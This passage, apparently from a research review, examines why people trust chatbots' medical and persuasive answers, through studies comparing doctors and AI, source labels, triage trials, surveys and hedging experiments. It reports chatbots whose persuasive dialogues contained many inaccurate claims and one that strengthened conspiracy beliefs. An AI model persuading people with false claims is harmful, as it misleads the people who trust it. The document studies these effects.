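The evidence on attention is mixed. People in the UK experiments could stop after two turns but carried on for seven on average, so a conversation can hold the attention of those who engage with it. But in the vaccination trial and both studies of conspiracy theories, more people dropped out of the dialogues than stopped reading the text. When Sehgal and colleagues set the same minimum time for both, the text did just as well as the dialogue.

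If dialogue changes beliefs mainly through its content, it matters whether that content is true. Hackenburg and colleagues used an LLM to check the claims in their conversations, and it rated 81% as accurate. Instructing models to use more facts made them more persuasive but often less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

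The errors don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. People may also have given false claims as much weight as true ones. If a specific figure persuades them whether or not it is right, a dialogue that supplies more figures can mislead them more than a short text would.

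These studies can't show whether turn-taking itself adds to that danger. The chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories and rumours, or for vaccination, were mostly defending well-supported positions, and many political questions have no correct answer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues cite other research in which an AI used the same approach to strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. A direct test would have a chatbot argue for both true and false claims with some people, and give others the same arguments as a fixed text.

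## Doctors' answers and AI answers rated without knowing the source

If dialogues change minds mainly through their content, people might also trust a chatbot's advice more than they should because it is well written, whether or not it comes in a conversation.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how people judge medical answers without a dialogue in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025; first released in 2024 as *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*). They recruited 300 people online to judge short answers to real medical questions, some written by doctors and some by an LLM. Each answer was a single text below the question. Participants didn't ask anything themselves or watch a reply appear, so any preference for the AI's answers had to come from the text.

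### How the researchers sorted the answers

The 150 questions and the doctors' answers came from HealthTap, an online platform where registered physicians reply to the public. The researchers had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was completely accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if none chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". Of the AI answers, 56% were high accuracy and 44% were low accuracy.

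One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drain between the ribs. GPT-3 answered in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader with no medical training has little reason to doubt GPT-3's answer.

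The experiments used 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. Each participant read ten, chosen at random.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy ones, which is close to chance. Their confidence averaged about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

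In the second, another 96 people rated the answers without being told the source. Since people evidently can't recognise GPT-3's writing, opinions about AI are unlikely to have influenced these ratings much. The table shows averages on a scale from 1 to 5, except for the share judged valid.

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
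| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would search for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors' on all three. They trusted the high-accuracy AI answers only 0.20 points more than the low-accuracy ones, a gap that could be due to chance (p = .156). The margin of error, estimated from the p-values, is roughly a quarter of a point, so readers may have had some ability to tell good AI answers from bad ones, but not much.

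The figures on following the advice are weaker evidence. Willingness to follow it did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer (p = .094), and the question asked participants to imagine that they were asking their doctor. The ratings therefore show how people might treat such advice from their doctor rather than from a chatbot. Shekar and colleagues also warn that inaccurate answers could lead people to seek unnecessary medical attention, but the differences on that question were not statistically significant (p = .26). Seeing a doctor may also be the safest response to bad advice.

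The third experiment added labels naming a source, and its results belong with other studies of labels below.

### Were the low-accuracy answers wrong?

An answer could count as low accuracy without containing a definite error. Three grades of "maybe" were enough, and the grading instructions defined "maybe" as information that is debatable or depends heavily on the situation. Some participants who trusted a low-accuracy answer may have missed only that it was too general.

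The four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of them graded the doctors' answers too, and gave those an average of 8.1 out of 9 for accuracy, compared with 7.0 for the AI's. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, gave the doctors' answers 8.2 and the AI's 8.1, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = .226).

Shekar and colleagues see this as bias against AI among the physicians who knew the source. If so, the low-accuracy answers were better than their grades suggest, and participants were less wrong to trust them. But knowing that an AI wrote an answer may also lead a physician to check it more carefully. In that case, the prose misled the other physicians too, and the result is more worrying. The grades alone can't show which explanation is right. The researchers would have had to check the disputed answers against medical references.

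Other studies have found similar disagreements between patients and physicians. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, which concerned inflammatory bowel disease, physicians considered doctors' answers more accurate than ChatGPT's (p = .02), while patients thought the opposite (p < .001). *Human vs. artificial intelligence* used difficult questions about drug treatment that healthcare professionals had sent in. The evaluators found factual errors three to eight times as often in ChatGPT's answers as in physicians'. However, they recognised almost every chatbot answer, so it's again hard to tell whether their ratings reflect expertise or suspicion of AI.

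### What readers liked about the AI's answers

Length doesn't explain these results, though it is an obvious candidate given Sundar's rule of thumb that length means strength. The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the high-accuracy AI answers 44 and the low-accuracy ones 40. The three groups also didn't differ detectably in emotional tone or in a standard readability score.

Shekar and colleagues used three crude measures, which can't establish their conclusion that linguistic differences didn't affect the ratings. Readability formulas count syllables and words per sentence, so they would miss much of what makes the doctors' answers awkward. One doctor pasted the patient's whole question into the reply. Another left a bracket open and misspelled several words while advising a football player on taping fingers. Some answers begin with a heading that cuts the first sentence in two. Participants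 found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' (p < .0001), and this was the only rating on which the low-accuracy AI answers were clearly ahead.

Spelling mistakes alone can reduce trust by a similar amount. Witchel, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, showed 301 people in the UK short answers about multiple sclerosis, with or without five misspelled words. Misspellings lowered trust by 8.9 points out of 100, and putting five words in capitals lowered it by 6.4. Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, found that two typing errors lowered trust by 5.9 points and five lowered it by 13.5, nearly half the gap between the most and least trusted texts.

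The high-accuracy AI answers were rated 0.41 points higher than the doctors' answers, a gap of about 10% of a five-point scale. Five misspellings per answer could account for a gap that size. But only one of the five doctors' answers that Shekar and colleagues reproduce, the one about taping, has that many, so spelling probably explains only a small part of the gap.

The answers also differed in content, and some of the preference for the AI's may have been deserved. Readers are right to find a direct reply more useful than a copy of the question. HealthTap's doctors also may not have tried to give their most thorough answers, according to PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice*. These doctors are a low standard for prose, so the comparison may reflect hurried writing as much as any quality of LLMs.

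Most similar studies can't rule out length as the reason AI answers are rated higher. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, AI replies scored 3.96 for satisfaction and clinicians' replies 3.05, but the AI's were nearly six times as long. Readers were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians (correlation 0.23, p = .002), but the correlation for AI replies was not statistically significant (0.10, p = .16). Perhaps extra length helps only until a reply covers the question, although the two correlations are too close to show a real difference. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, the AI's answer was also longer and more structured, and its biggest advantage was in ratings of whether its length was appropriate.

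Doctors and chatbots also handle missing information differently. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, physicians often answered a patient's first message with a series of questions, while chatbots usually listed possible explanations, starting with the most likely. Asking questions is often better medical practice, but someone who rates only the first reply will probably find the list more complete. The chatbots' replies also scored as harder to read on readability formulas, so simple wording can't explain their appeal.

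Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, had assistants code 65 pairs of physician and ChatGPT replies to medical questions posted to a Reddit forum for doctors to answer, without telling them who had written which. ChatGPT's replies seemed much less rushed than the physicians', more attentive to the patient's own details and more clearly structured, but contained about as much jargon. The researchers linked these features to how much empathy readers saw in the replies but didn't test which of them raised trust.

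Shekar and colleagues' results fit the idea that good prose makes errors harder to notice, but they compared whole answers, which can differ in more than their prose. To find out which feature has this effect, researchers would have to change one at a time. They could have an LLM tidy up the doctors' answers without altering the advice, or add the same medical error to a polished answer and a clumsy one.

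### Can prose explain the effect of dialogue?

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero kept the wording the same or nearly the same across formats, as did Anderl and colleagues, so good prose can't explain the effects of format they found.

Readers in an experiment by Huschens and colleagues found ChatGPT's prose clearer than Wikipedia's but no more trustworthy, which suggests that LLM prose doesn't always earn more trust than human writing. Wikipedia's editors have usually corrected the faults that make a forum reply look careless, so an LLM may gain the most trust when the alternative is badly written.

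That can't be the whole explanation, because people can also rate an LLM's answers above text that an institution has published. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, patients rated ChatGPT's answers 0.70 points higher on a 7-point scale, averaged over satisfaction, comprehensibility, trust and reassurance. Patients commented most often on clarity, but some also called the websites superficial and praised ChatGPT's detail. Huschens and colleagues' texts were short factual entries, which left less room for one version to be more helpful than the other.

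Wording and format are therefore best seen as separate influences on trust. A chatbot combines them, so experiments that hold the wording fixed may underestimate how much more people trust a real chatbot than a hurried forum reply.

### What a doctor's name adds

In real life, people usually know whether a doctor or a chatbot has answered them. In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The label was random, so it was often false.

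| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Label: doctor | Label: AI | Label: doctor assisted by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| High-accuracy AI answers | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

The doctor label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers by 0.45 points compared with the AI label (p = .013). For the low-accuracy answers the rise was 0.16 points, and trust did not differ detectably among the three labels (p = .49). Shekar and colleagues didn't test whether the two rises differed from each other, and each label had only about 33 readers, but they suggest that a trusted name and an accurate answer reinforce each other. If so, the label would help readers tell good answers from bad. The labels had no detectable effect on willingness to follow the advice.

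Larger experiments confirm that people trust medical advice more when they believe it came from a doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical, medically checked advice labeled as coming from a physician, an AI, or both. In the first of their two studies, people rated the physician's advice as more reliable than the AI's by 0.28 standard deviations. In the second, they were also more willing to follow the physician's advice, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. Advice attributed to both a physician and an AI did no better than advice attributed to an AI alone.

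The label did not change how easy people found the advice to understand, so it doesn't improve every rating of an answer. It also didn't affect curiosity about the service that had supposedly given the advice. When participants could save a link to that service, 19.3% did so if the advice was labeled as a physician's and 18.5% if it was labeled as an AI's.

Naming a doctor as the source seems to raise readers' trust more than naming an AI lowers it. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, readers rated the trustworthiness of nutrition texts marked as AI-written at 5.21 out of 7, compared with 5.38 for texts with no stated source (p = .061).

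Ruben and colleagues compared how a reply's text and its label affect trust. They showed each of 1,454 people one reply, from either the Reddit forum or ChatGPT, and labeled it as written by either a physician or a chatbot. The table shows how much people trusted the reply on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Label: physician | Label: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's text | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician's text | 3.12 | 2.76 |

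ChatGPT's text added 0.82 points regardless of the label, and the physician label added 0.36 points regardless of the text, with no sign that the two effects reinforced each other. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) likewise found that both the real source and the label affected trust. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, people in that study trusted the LLM's text more but preferred the human label.

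ChatGPT's text produced twice the gain that GPT-3's high-accuracy answers did in Shekar and colleagues' experiment. Length may account for some of the difference. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52 in the larger collection from which Ruben and colleagues drew theirs. ChatGPT was also newer than GPT-3, and current models make fewer errors than either.

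When replies were honestly labeled, people trusted the chatbot's more than the physicians' (3.58 versus 3.12). Telling readers that a chatbot wrote the text reduced the chatbot's advantage by less than half. Ruben and colleagues didn't check whether the replies were correct, so readers may have had good reason to prefer the chatbot's.

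## Chatbots and usual sources compared in health decisions

Besides judging the reply, a patient who consults a chatbot has to describe the problem, work out which parts of the answer matter, and decide whether to stay in bed or call an ambulance.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people make health decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, each read up to two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. They then chose a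 course of action and named every condition they considered relevant.

The researchers randomly assigned some participants to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, an LLM that searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

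### Good answers from the models, poor answers from their users

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no human in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition came up in the chat with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
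| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time. The control group was also more likely to name a condition that the doctors had marked as serious.

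Using a chatbot made no detectable difference to how often people chose the correct course of action. About 43% of all responses were correct, compared with the 20% that guessing would produce. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The fall from about 95% to under 35% partly reflects the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses didn't lower the score, so longer lists were more likely to count as correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because both groups answered the same question in the same way.

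The models were also less useful for choosing a course of action, which matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. Someone who copied Llama 3's own choices would have been right 49% of the time, not much more often than the participants were.

In the experiment, people who used chatbots chose the wrong care about as often as people who used their normal sources. This is better evidence that these chatbots were no improvement on a web search than that they made decisions worse. Asking an LLM about symptoms can still be dangerous, as Rebecca Payne, one of the researchers, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*.

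### Where the right answers got lost

Some were lost because users never gave the model the necessary details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's opening message gave only part of the relevant information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. They note that in one conversation about gallstones, the user never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that might have pointed to the cause.

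Doctors deal with this problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis. A patient who types a question into a chatbot has to guess which details a doctor would have asked about.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, they focused on a single term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Users sometimes corrected such errors. One person whose symptoms Llama 3 had misinterpreted redirected the conversation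 and reached the correct conclusion.

Many correct suggestions appeared in the chat but never reached the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Only 34% of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions users named in their final answers. Picking one of the chatbot's suggestions at random would have worked almost as well, so users could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

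### One headache, two opposite answers

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a severe headache. The cause is a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain and needs emergency treatment. Two participants gave GPT-4o similar descriptions of the headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a typical sign of this kind of bleeding. The other person had read the same scenario and evidently didn't realize that the timing mattered.

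Even so, GPT-4o should not have advised lying down. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, which is on the doctors' list for this scenario and is itself an emergency. The chatbot should have recognized the danger from the symptoms already described, or at least asked how the headache had started.

Trusting the chatbot would be overreliance for the person told to lie down, while doubting it would be underreliance for the other person and could be just as dangerous. Neither could tell from the reply alone whether the advice was right.

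### How much of this was overtrust?

In Bean and colleagues' study, users often failed to take good advice. With GPT-4o, a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations but appeared in fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers. So in at least 31 of every 100 cases, the user left out a correct suggestion that was on the screen.

Those users didn't necessarily distrust the chatbot. Suppose it suggests both a migraine and a hemorrhage, and the user writes down only the migraine when the right answer is a hemorrhage. That user has accepted a wrong suggestion and rejected a right one. Making people trust chatbots more or less in general wouldn't fix this, because they would still have to choose between suggestions from the same source.

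There was some sign of misplaced trust. One participant explained a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". People who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes (p < .001), even though they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. Unless they learned their scores, they were judging GPT-4o by how the conversation had felt. Users of the other two models were no more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs.

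But the chatbots didn't make people more confident in their own decisions. GPT-4o and Llama 3 users were about as confident in their choice of care as the control group, and Command R+ users were less confident (p = .002). If conversation gave people a false sense of certainty, the chatbot users should have been more confident than the control group.

The experiment compared chatbots with everything else people might use, so it can't isolate the effect of the dialogue format. But it suggests how dialogue could hurt people without inflating their trust. An NHS page about headaches lists the warning signs, including ones the reader hadn't thought of, while a chatbot tends to respond to whatever the user mentions. Perhaps the control group named more relevant conditions because the pages they read listed what to look for. To test this, researchers would have to give some people the chatbot and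 others a fixed page with the same medical content.

The scenarios were also fictional, and participants earned £2.25 each. People with real symptoms feel them instead of reading about them, and have more reason to be careful, but they may also be frightened or in pain.

### Would newer models do better?

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. But greater medical knowledge alone might not help people identify the right condition, because the 2024 models already identified it in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario. It would help more with choosing the course of action, which those models got right only 56% of the time.

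One of the researchers argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* provides some support for this. The study tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The tool recognized classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but underestimated the urgency of 52% of all the emergencies. It advised patients on the verge of respiratory failure to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

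No members of the public took part in that test, so it shows what the tool recommends, not what people do with its advice. Still, it changes how we should think about users ignoring good advice, because people who followed this tool more faithfully would also follow it when its advice was to wait.

A chatbot can get more of the necessary details by asking for them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before diagnosing. The researchers checked the results against diagnoses that some participants had received from a clinician.

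The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the version that let users lead (p < .001). The clinician's diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions 78% of the time when it asked standard medical questions and 72% when it chose its own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people valued a chatbot that asked for missing context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

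Breda and colleagues' result is encouraging, but they measured only whether the chatbot's five suggestions included the right diagnosis, not whether users recognized it or chose suitable care. A list of five is also longer than the two or so suggestions that Bean and colleagues' participants struggled to choose between.

Developers can't easily replace human testers with simulated ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real participants did. The simulated patients also did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

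The closest match to the original experiment with a newer model is a trial that Huazhong University of Science and Technology registered in China. It enrolled 6,360 people, randomly assigned them to use the LLM DeepSeek or a search engine, and finished in July 2025. According to its description on Veeva's trial registry, the researchers planned to compare participants' decisions with their first guesses, which would show whether each source improved or worsened their judgment. The results don't appear to be public yet.

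The control group in any new trial will also differ. Search engines rarely showed AI-written summaries when Bean and colleagues collected their data, but people who use one now may also be reading an LLM's answer, just without a conversation. That would make the comparison less useful for judging LLMs in general but more useful for judging the dialogue format.

### ChatGPT against Google in a small lab study

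*Trusting the Search* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Google. In a university lab, 21 people looked up answers to six real health questions, such as how to treat dry eyes or whether anxiety can cause constant shortness of breath. They used each tool for three questions and could rephrase their searches and ask follow-up questions until they were satisfied.

Participants trusted the information from ChatGPT slightly more than Google's, rating it 4.05 out of 5 compared with 3.77 (p = .017). They also trusted ChatGPT itself more than Google (3.58 versus 3.31, p = .02). But they were no more inclined to use ChatGPT than Google for health questions in future (3.52 versus 3.57).

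This study is weak evidence. Most participants were aged 18 to 24, and each person used both tools, so they could easily guess what the researchers were comparing. The two tools gave different answers, and the researchers didn't check whether they were correct, so the extra trust in ChatGPT might have been deserved. It might also have come from the absence of advertising, since many participants complained about commercial content in Google's results. The study used a July 2023 version of ChatGPT that couldn't search the web.

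The researchers also emphasize that trust in the information was related to trust in the tool for Google (correlation 0.61) but not for ChatGPT (0.28). With only 21 people, the gap between those correlations is too small to show a real difference.

In the interviews, one participant said they would ignore online advice to take a pill but follow advice to drink water and stay in bed. People who sort advice by risk in this way can safely believe a chatbot fairly readily, as long as the advice that sounds harmless is harmless. But some harmful advice also sounds harmless, such as the advice to lie down in a dark room.

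### Helpful, convenient and only somewhat accurate

Surveys show that many people use chatbots for health while doubting what they read. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In that survey, 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. Of these users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful.

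Users were much less positive about accuracy in an earlier Pew survey of 5,111 US adults, from October 2025. For *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) asked everyone who got health information from a source, even rarely, how accurate it was.

| Source | Users who called its information extremely or very accurate |
|---|---|
| Health care providers | 65% |
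| Major health websites | 48% |
| AI chatbots | 18% |
| Social media | 7% |

Most chatbot users rated the information "somewhat accurate", the middle option, and 23% rated it not too accurate or not at all accurate. But 48% found it highly convenient and 41% found it very easy to understand.

The 47% and 18% figures are compatible because they come from different people, who answered different questions eight months apart. Information can also be helpful without being highly accurate, for instance by suggesting what to ask at the next appointment. In the June survey, 22% of all adults used chatbots to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. In those cases a professional is already involved and may catch a mistake. The risk is greater for the 25% who tried to find the cause of their symptoms and the 15% who wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor. Bean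 and colleagues' participants did poorly on both tasks.

Part of the doubt also comes from people who hardly use chatbots. About 40% of adults in the October survey had got health information from one, but nearly half of those did so only rarely. The Pew Research Center reports that fewer than half (45%) of the people who did so often called the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of the rest. Regular use may build trust, deserved or not, or people who trust chatbots may use them more.

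A Gallup poll reported by PBS also found divided opinion. About a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health advice, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Yun and Bickmore found that trust varied little between chatbots, search engines and other online sources, though their sample included few chatbot users.

Cost helps explain why people consult a source they doubt. According to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), 27% of recent users in a Gallup survey didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% couldn't. A somewhat accurate answer may be worth having for someone who would otherwise get no advice.

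However, people's stated doubts about chatbots only partly protect them from trusting an answer too much. As Anderl and colleagues' participants showed, people can trust a kind of source less in general and still find its particular answers more credible. People who believe that chatbots are sometimes wrong also can't tell from that belief alone whether a particular answer is wrong.

Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that about one in seven users avoided a clinical visit after using AI. Many may have been right to stay home, but a survey can't show how many needed a doctor.

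## Uncertainty put into words

An assistant could show people which answers to check by starting its less reliable ones with a hedge, an expression of doubt such as "I'm not sure, but". It can use hedges in both speech and text, without extra buttons or labels.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of this idea, run in September 2023. The researchers asked 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional "AI system A". The replies came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose four questions it had answered correctly and four it had got wrong.

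One group saw the replies without hedges. For the second group, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but I would guess". For the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group had no AI. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
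|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Said they had searched the internet | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Wish to use the system, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

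First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of words matters, but the two hedged groups didn't differ detectably in agreement or accuracy. The only clear difference was that people who read first-person hedges were less keen to use the system than people who read impersonal ones.

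The two wordings may work differently. Impersonal hedges made people less likely to agree with the particular replies that carried them. That group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged replies and 70.9% of hedged ones. In the first-person group, the gap was smaller (79.5% and 73.4%) and not statistically significant. But when the AI gave a wrong reply without a hedge, this group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system. When asked why the AI had expressed doubt, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed its limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group.

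### Worse than having no AI

People without AI were right more often than people who saw unhedged replies, and they were quicker, taking 1.57 minutes per question instead of 2.13. First-person hedges brought accuracy close to that of the group without AI, though the researchers didn't test that comparison. Nearly everyone without AI searched the internet, while most people with AI didn't. Even with hedges, people who saw a wrong reply were much less likely to reach the right answer than people who saw no reply.

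This result depends on how often the AI was wrong. If people responded to right and wrong replies at the rates in the table, an AI without hedges would have to be right about 75% of the time for its users to match the group without AI. With first-person hedges, the figure would be about 58%. Many current assistants probably exceed both figures on questions this clearly worded, so the experiment is stronger evidence against using inaccurate assistants than against using assistants in general.

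### What a hedge is worth

Kim and colleagues chose at random which replies to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the reply was right. People's accuracy probably rose anyway because the AI was right only half the time and other sources did better, so anything that made people rely on it less would have helped. The experiment therefore can't show whether hedges help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

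Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and hedges 50 of them. The hedged answers are right 50% of the time and the other 50 are right 90% of the time, so 25 + 45 = 70 answers are right. A reader can reject every hedged answer, or look each one up in another source that is right 80% of the time.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Right in the end if the reader looks up hedged answers |
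|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader ignores hedges | 70 | 30 | 0 | – |
| Reader heeds well-placed hedges | 45 | 5 | 25 | 85 |
| Reader heeds random hedges | 35 | 15 | 35 | 75 |

If the hedges are well placed, a reader who rejects the hedged answers accepts 5 wrong answers instead of 30, but also loses 25 right ones. That loss is worth accepting when the answers concern chemotherapy, but not when they concern garlic. Looking up the hedged answers is better still, because the reader ends up with 85 right answers, though it takes 50 searches.

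When the assistant hedges at random, the same 50 searches raise the number of right answers to only 75. A reader who rejects the hedged answers loses 35 right ones, and 30% of the answers they accept are wrong, the same share as if they had ignored the hedges. Random hedges can also lead to fewer right answers. If the assistant were right 90% of the time, looking up a random half of its answers in the less accurate source would lower the total from 90 to 85.

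Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the placement of hedges directly. In their study, 210 people in the UK were shown recordings of a person telling an AI which puzzle pieces to place. Participants had to judge from the AI's message whether it had picked the right piece, and only one group could see the pieces. The AI had picked correctly on only 36% of the moves.

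| What the AI's message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 79% | 78% |
| Added description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

Well-placed hedges made people less likely to accept wrong moves and only slightly less likely to accept right ones. People who read these hedges judged the moves about as well as the group that could see the pieces. The same hedges helped much less when the model's own uncertainty determined where they were placed, because that uncertainty did not predict its errors in this part of the task. Of the moves it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. When such a hedge was attached to a right move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, though this result is based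 on only 13 moves.

The experiment used a puzzle, which is very different from a medical question. Developers also couldn't reproduce its well-placed hedges, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong when they added them. But the experiment suggests that readers take hedges seriously wherever they appear, so an assistant needs to hedge the claims that are more likely to be wrong.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

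LLMs often have better information about their reliability than their prose conveys. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this gap in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025).

The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it uses to choose its next word. For a multiple-choice question, they scaled the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D to add up to 100% and took the probability of the chosen letter. For a short trivia answer, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and took the probability of "true". Participants, who never saw these numbers, read the model's explanation of its answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. In the researchers' illustration, a model gives its answer a probability of 46%, while a reader of its explanation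 puts it at 95%.

The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well readers' confidence does. To measure each match, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |average confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

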